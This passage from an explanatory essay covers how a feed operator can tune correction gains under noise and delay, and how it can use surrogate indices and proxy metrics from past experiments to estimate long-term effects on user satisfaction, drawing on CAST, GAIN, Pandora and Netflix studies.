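| 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.01 |

The operator doesn't need to find the best gain exactly, because halving or doubling it raises the variance by only about 20% to 30%. But a gain of 1 produces almost ten times the variance of the best gain, and a gain of 0.01 produces about five times as much.

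A gain of 0.095 amounts to averaging over roughly ten readings. After adding back the corrections already made, the operator is in effect taking a weighted average in which each reading counts 9.5% less than the one after it. The ten most recent readings carry 63% of the weight.

With the monthly survey, r = 0.01 means the correct setting drifts enough to change satisfaction by about 0.01 points over a year. If the drift were 0.1 points a year, r would be about 1 and the best gain about 0.6. With only 1,000 users in each group, the noise variance would be ten times as large, and the best gain for the same drift would fall to about 0.27. An operator therefore has to consider both the speed of change and the survey noise when choosing a gain.

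The best gain also depends on how often the operator adjusts. Suppose the operator spreads the monthly interviews over 30 nights and adjusts every night. Each reading has 30 times the error variance, and only a thirtieth of a month's drift occurs between readings. This divides r by 900 and the best gain by about 30, so a gain of 0.095 a month becomes about 0.003 a night. The total correction over a month hardly changes. Nightly adjustment does no harm in this model if the operator reduces the gain to match, but a nightly gain of 0.1 would be about 30 times too high.

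### When readings arrive late

So far each reading has been current. Now suppose the operator adjusts every month using readings that are 12 months old. By the time the first correction shows up in the readings, the operator has made 12 more.

Ignoring noise, and with readings k months late, the error follows

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ − g xₙ₋ₖ.

To find when errors die out, try a solution that multiplies by a factor λ each month. It has to satisfy λᵏ(1 − λ) = g. Errors die out if every such λ, including complex ones, has an absolute value below 1. As the gain rises from zero, the first λ to reach that limit represents a cycle that turns through an angle of π/(2k + 1) each month. At that point g equals |1 − λ|, which is 2·sin(π/(4k + 2)). The condition for stability is therefore

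0 < g < 2·sin(π/(4k + 2)).

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, states this limit in the equivalent form 2·cos(kπ/(2k + 1)) and credits it to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. For a 12-month delay, the limit is 2·sin(π/50), or about 0.126. At the limit, satisfaction keeps rising and falling in a 50-month cycle.

Avoiding overshoot requires a lower gain. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (2009) gives kᵏ/(k + 1)ᵏ⁺¹ as the upper limit on the gain for solutions that settle without oscillating.

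| Delay in months | Highest stable gain | Highest gain without overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.445 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.241 | 0.057 |
| 12 | 0.126 | 0.029 |

A gain of 0.095, which is best for slow drift when readings are current, is still stable with a 12-month delay. But after a disturbance, satisfaction would swing back and forth every four and a half years, and the swings would take nearly four years to halve. A swing would look like a steady trend to an operator watching for a year or two.

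For long delays, the stability limit on the gain is close to 1.57 divided by the number of steps in the delay. Adjusting every night with year-old readings requires a gain below about 0.0043 for stability, and below about 0.001 to avoid overshoot.

### Staying slower than the system

A gradual response causes similar trouble. Suppose the effect of a change approaches its final size exponentially, with 63% appearing within 26 weeks, as in the earlier illustration. If the operator corrects a fraction of the current error each week, satisfaction overshoots when that fraction exceeds about 1/(4 × 26), or 1%. If the system responds twice as slowly, the limit falls to about 0.5%.

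Engineers have proved general results of this kind for algorithms that steer power grids and other physical systems using live measurements. They call the requirement timescale separation, meaning that the optimiser must be slow relative to the system it steers. Hauswirth, Bolognani and colleagues (2019), in *Timescale Separation in Autonomous Optimization*, studied what happens when an optimiser and a system that are each stable on their own act on each other. They proved that the combination settles if the gain is below

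γ / (ζL).

Here γ is larger for systems that settle faster, ζ reflects how much a change in the settings disturbs the system, and L measures how strongly the optimiser's next move depends on the system's current state. Measurements taken before the system has settled partly reflect earlier settings, as the operator's survey readings do.

This limit guarantees stability, but exceeding it doesn't always cause instability. In one simulation, the system became unstable above ten times the limit. In another, it became unstable only above 290 times the limit, but at 200 times it already converged much more slowly than the optimiser would have with an instantly responding system. So raising the gain to get results sooner may delay them, even while the system is still stable.

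Hauswirth and colleagues also found that some kinds of optimiser are unsuitable at any fixed speed. One example moves by the same amount whether the error is large or small, so it keeps jumping back and forth across the target. A manager who raises a ranking weight one notch whenever satisfaction is down, and lowers it one notch whenever satisfaction is up, follows much the same rule.

Timescale separation is not always necessary. *A Stability Condition for Online Feedback Optimization without Timescale Separation* (2024) proves stability without it under suitable assumptions, and *Removing Time-Scale Separation in Feedback-Based Optimization via Estimators* (2025) uses estimators to avoid the need for it. The feed's operator could record recent corrections, estimate how much of their effect is still to come, and correct only the error that this effect won't remove. This would allow faster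 adjustment, but only if the operator knew the response time.

Holding each setting for a while avoids some of that difficulty. Ray, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, analysed populations that adapt gradually to each decision. In each period, a fraction 1 − λ of the remaining response occurs, so a fraction λⁿ of the full response remains after n periods. Their algorithms keep a decision fixed for n periods, measure the result and then update. The required n grows in proportion to 1/log(1/λ), so slower populations need longer waits.

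Researchers ran simulations based on SFpark, a San Francisco pilot project that changed street parking prices about every eight weeks to keep 60% to 80% of spaces occupied. On one block, they estimated that 4.1% of the remaining response to a new price occurred each week (λ = 0.959), so only 28% of the full response had occurred after eight weeks, and reaching 90% would have taken more than a year. Yet eight weeks was a reasonable interval in the simulations, and longer ones did worse on that block. An algorithm given the relationship between price and occupancy could allow for the unfinished response, while one that had to learn it from trial changes did better with more frequent updates because it needed more trials.

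The operator of the feed doesn't have to wait for life satisfaction to settle completely either, but should know roughly how much of the response is still to come. Parking occupancy responds about as slowly as life satisfaction does in the feed's 26-week illustration. But parking sensors measure occupancy far more precisely than a survey measures satisfaction, so eight weeks may be too short for the feed.

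### Choosing the interval, window, gain and threshold

For regular monthly corrections, the operator can calculate the best gain for the noise and drift, look up the highest gain that the delay allows without overshoot, and use the smaller of the two. With r = 0.01 and readings a year late, the first is 0.095 and the second is 0.029, so the operator would use 0.029. If the operator doesn't know the delay, it is safer to assume a long one.

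Corrections can be larger when they are less frequent. If the operator changes the setting once a year and waits for a reading that shows the result, each decision accounts for the previous correction. The limits in the first row of the delay table then apply, and noise becomes the main reason for caution. A yearly correction of half the measured error would remove an old error faster than monthly corrections with a gain of 0.029. But the operator would have fewer chances to notice a problem, so it still makes sense to take monthly readings and be ready to reverse a harmful change.

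The averaging window and the gain both determine how much noise gets smoothed out, so the operator should choose them together. A low gain already averages over many readings. Also feeding a 12-month moving average into the correction makes the data another five and a half months older on average. If readings already arrive a year late, the moving average lowers the highest stable gain from 0.126 to about 0.091.

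New features need a launch threshold instead of a gain. The operator should shrink the estimate, subtract the cost of the change, and launch if the result is positive. For small repeated corrections, a range in which the operator does nothing can save effort. SFpark left prices alone when occupancy was between 60% and 80%. Such a range also keeps the operator from reacting to most noise, but it lets a slow decline continue until it reaches the edge of the range.

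Caution also has drawbacks. A strict launch threshold discards many small improvements, and a low gain lets the feed fall behind as its users change. Even with the best possible corrections, late readings limit how well the operator can do. Suppose the correct setting drifts by the equivalent of 0.1 points a year and readings are a year late. An operator who accounted perfectly for every past correction would still typically be off by about 0.11 points, which is as large as the improvements the company hopes to make. Surveying every user would reduce that only to about 0.10, because most of the error comes from changes too recent for the survey to detect. To do better, the operator needs a signal that arrives sooner.

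## When a fast signal can stand in for the slow outcome

Suppose the company finds that users who watch more video also report higher life satisfaction. Minutes watched would then help it guess which users are satisfied. But the company needs to know whether a new feed that raises minutes watched will raise satisfaction, and the correlation doesn't show that. People with more free time may both watch more and be more satisfied, in which case getting everyone to watch more might not make them more satisfied.

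Medicine has a famous example of this mistake. In the 1980s doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, and had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Nobody knew whether the drugs saved lives, according to *Preliminary report* (1989), the first publication from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). The trial took survivors with at least six extra beats an hour and randomised only those whose extra beats a drug could suppress, so the drugs had already succeeded by the fast signal, the number of extra beats.

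NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The researchers stopped both drugs early. Extra heartbeats still predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely.

### The surrogacy condition

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter requirement than correlation in 1989. Under Prentice's criterion, once we know a person's signal, learning which treatment they received adds nothing to what we know about their outcome. A slightly weaker version, about averages only, is enough for estimating average effects. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, writes it as

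E[Y | T, S, X] = E[Y | S, X].

Y is the slow outcome, such as life satisfaction a year from now. T is 1 for users who get the new feed and 0 for the others. S is the fast signal, or a set of them, and X stands for background facts recorded before the change, such as age. E[Y | …] is the average of Y among people who share the values listed after the bar. The equation holds when, among users with the same background and the same signals, those on the new feed end up as satisfied, on average, as those on the old one.

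If 35-year-olds who watch an hour a day on the new feed report an average satisfaction of 6.9 a year later, and those on the old feed report 7.1, minutes watched fails the condition. It may still correlate strongly with satisfaction within each group.

### Effects that bypass the signal

The condition fails if the change affects the outcome in a way the signal doesn't record. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of smaller school classes, which may raise pupils' later earnings partly through social and other skills that test scores miss. Similarly, a new feed could replace friends' posts with arguments between strangers without changing minutes watched.

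Something like this happened in CAST. If extra beats had been only a symptom of a damaged heart, suppressing them would have been useless but harmless. The additional deaths mean that the drugs had another, harmful effect. Arrhythmias killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs apparently caused fatal arrhythmias while suppressing mild ones.

Several signals together can predict a slow outcome better than one. Athey and colleagues describe a company that uses clicks on ads to predict purchases. Its past ads were informative, so people who clicked were usually interested in the product. A clickbait ad raises clicks without raising interest, so an analysis based on clicks alone would wrongly predict more sales. Also measuring time spent on the seller's website would remove some of this error, because people who feel tricked tend to leave.

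Noise can also make a signal miss part of an effect. Suppose a new feed improves satisfaction only by helping people sleep better, and the operator measures sleep with a question whose reliability is 0.65. In past data, a one-point difference between two users' answers corresponds on average to a 0.65-point difference in how well they really sleep. A prediction based on those answers would therefore capture only 65% of the new feed's benefit.

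### Causes that the signal and the outcome share

The condition can fail even if the change works entirely through the signal. Chen gives a two-line example:

S = T + U

Y = S + U

Here U is something nobody has recorded, such as free time, and it is unrelated to which feed a user gets. The new feed raises the signal by 1, which raises the outcome by 1, and it affects the outcome in no other way. But anyone who knows S and T can work out that U = S − T. Substituting this into the second line gives

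E[Y | S, T] = 2S − T.

T is still in the formula, so knowing who got the new feed does improve the prediction.

Users with equal signals but different feeds have different amounts of free time. Suppose two users both have a signal of 3. The user on the old feed has 3 units of free time and an outcome of 6. For the user on the new feed, one unit of the signal comes from the feed itself, so that user has only 2 units of free time and an outcome of 5.

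On the old feed, S equals U, so Y = 2S, and each extra unit of the signal appears to add two units to the outcome. An operator who learned the relation from that data would predict that the new feed raises the outcome by 2, double the true effect.

Randomising the feed doesn't prevent this. It balances free time between the two groups, so the operator can correctly measure the feed's effect on the signal. But it doesn't randomise how much users watch. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that an experiment on the treatment can't remove common causes of the signal and the outcome.

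Measuring the shared cause beforehand solves the problem. If X includes free time, the average outcome is S + U whichever feed the user gets, and the condition holds. The operator can't list every shared cause, but users' satisfaction and viewing habits before the change would reflect many of them. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for cases where important shared causes remain hidden.

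### Building a surrogate index

Athey and colleagues turned the surrogacy condition into a method for estimating long-term effects early. It needs two datasets. The first comes from the past and records people's signals, background facts and eventual outcomes. The second comes from the new experiment and records people's signals, background facts and whether they got the treatment, but their outcomes aren't known yet.

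The operator first uses the past data to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the signals and background facts. The formula's prediction is the surrogate index. The operator then calculates this index for every user in the new experiment. The average index for the new feed minus the average for the old one is the estimated long-run effect.

Suppose that in the past data each extra visit a week goes with 0.04 points more satisfaction, and each hour of viewing after midnight with 0.10 points less. The new feed raises visits by 0.5 a week and late viewing by 0.1 hours. With a linear formula, the estimated effect is

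0.5 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 0.10 = +0.01 points.

Without an index, a team would have to argue about whether the extra visits justify the late nights.

The method assumes the surrogacy condition and random, or nearly random, assignment in the new experiment. It also assumes that people with the same signals and background have the same average outcome in the new experiment as in the past data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The past data must also include people with signals similar to those in the new experiment, because a formula fitted to users who watch up to two hours a day gives only a guess for users who watch five.

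Evidence against a signal may not carry over either. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the CAST drugs, argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result to other kinds of heart disease. The trial studied only people who had suffered a heart attack within the previous two years.

The operator can't check these assumptions with the two data sets alone, because neither records both the treatment and the outcome. If the assumptions fail, the comparison still correctly measures the new feed's effect on a weighted combination of signals, but that effect may differ from the feed's effect on satisfaction.

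### A nine-year test with job training

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and had records of their employment for 36 quarters. The programme raised the average employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

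Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later records to see whether they could have known this earlier. They fitted the index on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there. The signals were employment, earnings and welfare payments in the first few quarters. The estimates below are in percentage points.

| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far | Surrogate index |
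|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so projecting the early effect forward would have given badly wrong estimates for years. With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result. It did nearly as well for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249.

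The full Riverside records also let Athey and colleagues test the assumptions. With one quarter of signals, participants later worked about 5 percentage points more than control group members with the same records and background. With six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. The comparability assumption held up less well, because people in Riverside worked about 1.1 points less than people elsewhere with the same records, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

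The index still worked well, probably because a difference that affects both groups equally cancels out when they are compared. It would not have cancelled if early jobs had lasted longer in Riverside than elsewhere.

The result depended heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy condition, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range was −7.6 to +19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so the data alone could not show whether the programme helped.

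This was also an easier problem than the feed's, because the signals included part of the outcome. The first six quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average, whereas minutes watched are not part of life satisfaction. An analyst working at the time would not have known that six quarters were enough and three were not. Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results, so later studies of similar programmes can reuse them.

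### When the index gets the direction wrong

The worst case is the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises a signal, the signal goes with better outcomes, and yet the change makes the outcome worse. Suppose a new feed raises viewing by 0.2 hours a day and each hour really is worth 0.5 points of satisfaction. The feed also shows more hostile posts, which lower satisfaction by 0.15 points however long people watch. The index predicts

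0.2 × 0.5 = +0.10,

but the true effect is

0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05.

The sign flips whenever the unrecorded harm exceeds the predicted benefit, so small predicted gains are the most vulnerable.

Shared causes of viewing and satisfaction can produce the paradox without any separate harm. Suppose each extra hour of viewing lowers satisfaction by 0.2 points, but people with more free time watch more and are more satisfied for other reasons. If each hour therefore appears to add 0.5 points in the past data, the index again predicts a gain of 0.10 points from 0.2 extra hours, while the true effect is 0.2 × (−0.2), or −0.04 points.

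In the first case, the operator needs a signal that picks up the hostile posts. In the second, more signals may not help, and the operator needs to know more about users before the change.

### Twenty-one months of advertising on Pandora

The surrogacy condition is especially hard to meet when a change is permanent. Unlike a training course that ends, a new feed keeps affecting people after the operator has measured the signals. Two users with identical signals in the first month may still have different outcomes if they spend the next year on different feeds. Sigerson and colleagues say that a permanent change violates the classical assumptions by definition. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) mentions continued exposure as a common reason for violations and reports evidence against both surrogacy and comparability in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash.

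An experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, shows how much can happen after the first month. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company kept nine randomly chosen groups on different amounts of advertising from June 2014 to April 2016. With the control group, the experiment covered almost 35 million listeners. The group with the most advertising heard 84% more ads per hour than the group with the least.

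In the final month, each additional ad per hour reduced listening time by 2.1%. The effect had kept growing until it levelled off after 12 to 15 months. An experiment lasting a month or two could have understated the effect by a factor of three.

Goli and colleagues also asked whether Pandora could have learned this without an experiment. The 18 million people in the control group heard different numbers of ads for ordinary reasons, such as how much advertisers wanted to reach people of their age in their city. They applied standard statistical methods to these differences and got the following results.

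| Method | Change in listening time per extra ad per hour |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Comparing listeners who heard more and fewer ads | −3.5% |
| The same, adjusting for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3% |
| Using differences in advertisers' demand by age and region | −11.5% |
| Following the same listeners over 20 months | −6.6% |

The experimental estimate was −2.3% for the listeners in the last row, who had all been active before the experiment. The other methods also wrongly suggested that more advertising would reduce paid subscriptions. In the experiment, each additional ad per hour raised the share of subscribers by 0.14 percentage points.

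One likely reason for the errors is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. People who listen for many hours use up the ads available to them and then hear fewer per hour, which makes advertising look more harmful than it is. Adjusting for more background facts made the error worse, and Pandora could not have known that without the experiment.

These methods estimated how ads affect listening, whereas a surrogate index relies on an estimate of how a signal relates to a later outcome. But an index fitted to ordinary usage data also compares people who differ in unrecorded ways. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe broadly expected such indices to be biased on platforms, and media companies doubted that they could ever fully separate the effects of early use from the traits that make some people heavy users.

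### Can a biased index still support good decisions?

An operator deciding whether to launch a feature may not need an accurate estimate. In Chen's example, the index doubles the true effect but preserves its sign. If it doubled every effect, it would also rank all changes correctly. Two organisations at the workshop reported that effects on their observational indices were highly correlated with long-term effects in A/B tests.

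*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) supports this view. It used a surrogate index for 18-month revenue to choose which customers to target. After the first month, the effects estimated with the index were indistinguishable from those calculated later from actual revenue. Targeting based directly on revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the existing policy. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison between targeting by the index and targeting by the true outcome had little statistical power and could have missed a real difference.

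The evidence from Netflix is weaker than the 95% agreement in its 200 tests suggests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) also considered a rule of launching only changes with a significant positive result. Of the changes that would launch based on the index, 79% would also launch based on the two-month data. Of those that would launch based on the two-month data, 65% would also launch based on the index. Together these figures imply that at most about a tenth of the tests had a significant positive two-month result, so a rule of launching nothing would have agreed with the two-month decision about 90% of the time. Noise in the two-month results may explain some of the disagreements, so the index could be somewhat better than it looks.

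A biased index is more dangerous when the operator needs to know the size of an effect. If a feature must raise satisfaction by 0.015 points to justify its cost, and the index shows a true gain of 0.01 as 0.02, the operator would launch the feature at a loss.

The index can also look much more precise than it is. Suppose the signals explain 4% of the variation in life satisfaction. The predictions then vary a fifth as much as people's actual answers, so the standard error of the estimated effect is also a fifth as large. With 6,300 users per group, the standard error is 0.0036 SD instead of 0.018 SD. A predicted gain of 0.01 SD would be statistically significant, but a harm of 0.02 SD that the signals don't capture would outweigh it, and a satisfaction survey of the same users would probably miss that harm. In the job-training data, the index based on one quarter had a 95% confidence interval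 of about 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points, well below the true effect of 6.4.

Operators may not notice when an index is this wrong. Chen analysed a marketing experiment with 64,000 customers in which an index missed the true effect by 25%. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time, but a test designed to detect such problems raised a warning in just 11% of random splits of the data. In another experiment, with 14 million users, the test did detect the problem. Larger samples don't fully solve the problem, because they also narrow the index's confidence intervals, so smaller violations of its assumptions are enough to make it misleading. Chen recommends that companies correct the index with any outcomes that have already arrived.

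For the feed, the index is safest for choosing between similar changes. If five versions of a new notification all disturb users' sleep by the same unrecorded amount, that harm doesn't affect which version the index ranks first. But the index could still favour all five over sending no notification, even if they all make users worse off. To find out which kinds of change the index can reliably compare, the operator needs past experiments that measured both the signals and satisfaction.

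## Choosing and weighting signals from past experiments

A company that has run many A/B tests can treat each test, rather than each user, as one observation. If the tests recorded both a fast signal and the slow outcome, the company can check whether the changes that raised the signal also raised the outcome. This works even if the surrogacy condition fails, but only if the next change resembles the earlier ones. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants warned that an index learned from notification tests could be very misleading about changes to ranking.

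The outcomes in this research are mostly business metrics that companies can measure within weeks, such as daily users or profit. The same methods can be used to study life satisfaction, though the findings may not hold for it.

### Alignment and noise

A good signal has to move with the outcome, and a test of ordinary size has to be able to detect the movement. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine both requirements in one number, which they call proxy quality. It is the correlation, across tests, between the measured effect on the signal and the true effect on the outcome:

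quality = ρ / √(1 + noise variance / signal variance).

Here ρ is the correlation between true effects on the signal and true effects on the outcome. The noise variance is the squared standard error of the signal's measured effect, and the signal variance is the variance across changes of the true effects on the signal.

Suppose the operator of the feed has two candidates. Signal A is a weekly question about whether time on the feed was well spent. Its true effects correlate at 0.9 with those on life satisfaction, but few users answer, so the noise variance is 8 times the signal variance. Signal B is return visits, with a correlation of only 0.5 and a noise ratio of 0.5625. Their qualities are

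A: 0.9 / √9 = 0.30

B: 0.5 / √1.5625 = 0.40.

At the original test size, B is the better guide, although it is much less closely aligned with satisfaction. With 16 times as many users in each test, both noise ratios fall to a sixteenth of their original values, and A scores 0.73 while B scores 0.49. A becomes the better guide when tests have about 2.8 times the original number of users. So the operator can't tell which signal is best without knowing how large the tests will be.

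Quality also gives the chance that the measured effect on the signal has the same sign as the true effect on the outcome. If all effects and errors follow normal distributions and the average change does nothing, that chance is

1/2 + arcsin(quality) / π.

The same scoring applies to the satisfaction survey. In the earlier example with 20 variants, true effects on satisfaction had a standard deviation of 0.01 and estimates had a standard error of 0.03, so the survey's noise ratio is 9 even though it correlates perfectly with what it measures.

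| Signal | Quality | Same sign as true effect | Quality with 16 times the users | Same sign as true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (time well spent) | 0.30 | 60% | 0.73 | 76% |
| B (return visits) | 0.40 | 63% | 0.49 | 66% |
| Life satisfaction survey | 0.32 | 60% | 0.80 | 80% |

A success rate of 63% is not much better than chance, but many of the mistakes involve changes that make little difference either way. If the operator launches every change that raises the signal, the average gain per test is about 0.4 × quality × the standard deviation of the true effects. Over 20 tests, launching based on return visits would raise life satisfaction by 0.032 SD, compared with 0.025 SD for launching based on the survey. In small tests, an imperfect signal can therefore be a better guide than a direct measurement of the outcome, even when the outcome has had time to respond fully.

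### Combining several signals

The operator can also use a weighted average of several signals. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose the weights that give the average the highest quality, and point out that investors solve the same problem when they choose a portfolio with a high return relative to risk. A signal's covariance with the outcome corresponds to the return, and the variance of its measured effects, including noise, corresponds to the risk. The operator gains little by giving large weights to both likes and comments if the same changes move both, just as an investor gains little by buying two shares that always rise and fall together.

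Suppose the true effects on A and B correlate at 0.6, their errors are unrelated, and we measure each signal in standard deviations of its true effects. For small tests, the best combination puts 22% of the weight on A and 78% on B, and its quality of 0.47 is clearly better than that of B alone. For tests 16 times as large, the best combination puts 75% on A and 25% on B, and its quality of 0.75 is barely better than that of A alone.

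Tripuraneni and colleagues tried this on 307 tests of a recommendation system, using three metrics that experts considered relevant to users' long-term satisfaction. They estimated the weights on three-quarters of the tests and scored them on the remaining quarter, rotating the quarters until every test had been used for scoring. To compute the proxy score, they took the tests with significant effects on both the signal and the long-term outcome, added a point for each test where the two effects had the same direction, subtracted one for each where the directions differed, and then rescaled the total.

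| Signal | Share of tests with a significant effect | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New composite | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Composite from an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Metric 1 | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Metric 2 | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Metric 3 | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The new composite's quality is 8% higher than the earlier method's, which implies about 8% more gain from the same tests. The improvement is modest, and the quality figures depend on the same model that chose the weights. The proxy score is a more independent check, though it treats noisy long-term results as the truth. Metric 3 shows why checking is useful, since it looked sensible to the experts but a mixture of the other two metrics did better at every test size.

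The noise in these tests depended almost entirely on the number of users, so the researchers could calculate the weights before a test began. Fixing the weights in advance also keeps a team from choosing ones that make its own feature look good.

Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, let people choose how much alignment to give up for precision, rather than fixing the trade-off with a single quality score. They measure each signal's sensitivity and directionality. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which the signal shows a significant effect, and directionality is the correlation between its short-term effects and the long-term effects on the outcome. Among 70 metrics in more than 300 tests, the sensitive ones tended to have poor directionality. A set of weights for combining metrics is Pareto optimal if no other set does better on one measure without doing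 worse on the other. To find such weights, Zito and colleagues divided the range of sensitivity into 14 bins and searched each bin for the weights with the highest directionality. The company then picked one composite from the resulting list.

In more than 500 tests over the following six months, that composite was significant 8.5 times as often as the short-term effect on daily active users, the company's main metric. It detected 72% of the significant long-term effects, compared with about 40% for the short-term effect on daily users. It was never significant in the wrong direction in these tests, and was less than 1% of the time in other analyses. But "long-term" here meant the last week of a 30-day test. Zito and colleagues advise companies to try larger or better-targeted tests before building a proxy.

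### Errors that the signal and the outcome share

Observed correlations between effects, such as the directionality measure, are seriously flawed because a test measures the signal and the outcome on the same people. If the group with the new feed happens to include more users with a lot of free time, it may watch more and report higher satisfaction whatever the feed does.

Placebo tests show how strong this can be. An analyst takes the users from a past test, ignores which feed they had, and randomly splits them into two new groups. The groups were not treated differently, so every true effect is zero. Sigerson and colleagues explain that if two metrics correlate among users, the estimated effects on them will still rise and fall together across many such tests.

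In real tests, the measured relationship is a sum:

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors.

Suppose minutes watched correlates at 0.3 with satisfaction among users, but changes that increase viewing have no effect on satisfaction on average. As before, true effects on return visits correlate at 0.5 with those on satisfaction, but suppose return visits and satisfaction are uncorrelated among users. If both signals are equally noisy, the measured effects on satisfaction correlate at 0.17 with those on minutes watched and at only 0.13 with those on return visits. Minutes watched therefore looks like the better signal, although it is useless for predicting effects on satisfaction. Running more tests of the same size would only make the company more confident in the wrong signal.

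Many signals in Tripuraneni and colleagues' data had sampling errors that correlated at about 0.6 with those of the long-term outcome, so this is not an extreme case. In their simulated example, the true effects correlate at 0.2 and the errors at 0.7, and the error variance is twice the true variance. The measured effects therefore correlate at about 0.53.

Larger tests are the simplest remedy. In the example, with 16 times as many users, the correlation falls to 0.03 for minutes watched and rises to 0.39 for return visits. But companies have a limited number of users to divide among tests, and they can't enlarge tests that have already ended.

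An analyst can instead estimate the shared error and subtract it. The covariance of the errors depends on how the two metrics vary together among users, which a test with millions of users measures very precisely. Tripuraneni and colleagues use a statistical model that separates true effects from noise. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) presents several estimators developed for use at Netflix. The total covariance estimator subtracts the average error covariance from the covariance of the measured effects, assuming that the error covariance is the same in every test. Another estimator uses the jackknife, a technique that leaves out one observation at a time. It relates each user's outcome to the average signal among the other users in that group, so the user's own error can't affect both.

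Splitting the users in each test avoids having to estimate the error. The analyst measures the effect on the signal in a random half of the users and the effect on satisfaction in the other half, so the two errors are independent. Both measurements are noisier, though, because each uses fewer people.

Analysts can also compare only the tests with the strongest effects, where noise matters less, but then a few unusual changes determine the result. Sigerson and colleagues also mention a 2026 case study from Meta by Day and colleagues, which uses past experiments as instruments (sources of random variation in the signals) to fit a model that predicts long-term effects in new tests. A penalty limits how strongly the model can react to noise.

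### Scoring signals by the decisions they produce

A company may care less about correlations than about what would have happened had it followed a signal. Chou and colleagues address this question with their method of splitting users, which also helps to compare launch thresholds. They work out which past changes the company would have launched if it had decided every test by a given signal, then add up those changes' true effects on the outcome.

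With normal distributions and an average effect of zero, the expected total is proportional to proxy quality, so both methods rank signals in the same order. But scoring decisions also works for more complicated rules and doesn't require assuming a particular distribution of effects. For example, a company can compare a rule that applies a significance threshold to a weighted signal with a rule that launches any improvement unless complaints rise.

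Without the split, the shared error returns. In the example, using minutes watched as the signal would appear to raise satisfaction by 0.043 SD over 20 tests, when the true gain is zero. Using return visits would appear to raise it by 0.032 SD, which is correct.

Splitting removes the false gain but makes the decisions slightly worse than they would be in practice, because each decision is based on fewer users. The quality of return visits would fall from 0.40 to 0.34 with two equal parts, but only to 0.39 with ten parts, using nine to decide and one to measure. Chou and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the results don't change much with the number of parts.

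Their analysis of 123 Netflix tests, which compared the company's existing launch rule with two new ones, passed that check. Using the same users throughout made one new rule look far better than the other, but with split users the two performed about equally, and both still beat the existing rule. The estimated 33% improvement that led Netflix to change its rule had p-values between 0.07 and 0.09, which is promising but not statistically significant by the usual standard.

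### When removing the noise makes the ranking worse

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, found that correcting for shared error can make a company more likely to choose the wrong signal. Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, analysed 262 experiments from one consumer platform, with 69 candidate signals. The outcome was profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it.

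For example, suppose signals C and D have true covariances with the outcome of 1.0 and 0.8, so C is better. Their error covariances are 1.0 and 0.4, so their measured covariances are 2.0 and 1.2 on average. Subtracting the error covariances brings these averages back to 1.0 and 0.8. C ranks first before and after the correction, but its lead shrinks from 0.8 to 0.2.

A limited number of tests gives only a rough estimate of that lead, and subtracting a precisely known quantity leaves the standard error unchanged. If the standard error is 0.4, the uncorrected comparison picks C about 98% of the time and the corrected one only 69%. To reach 98%, the corrected comparison would need a standard error a quarter as large, which would take 16 times as many tests.

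The argument depends on better signals also having larger shared errors. To check this, Provenzano measured how well effects on each signal in one half of the users matched effects on profit in the other half. Signals that matched better also tended to have sampling errors more strongly correlated with those of profit, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (95% interval 0.43 to 0.80). In this archive, then, the correlated errors that looked like contamination carried information about which signals were good.

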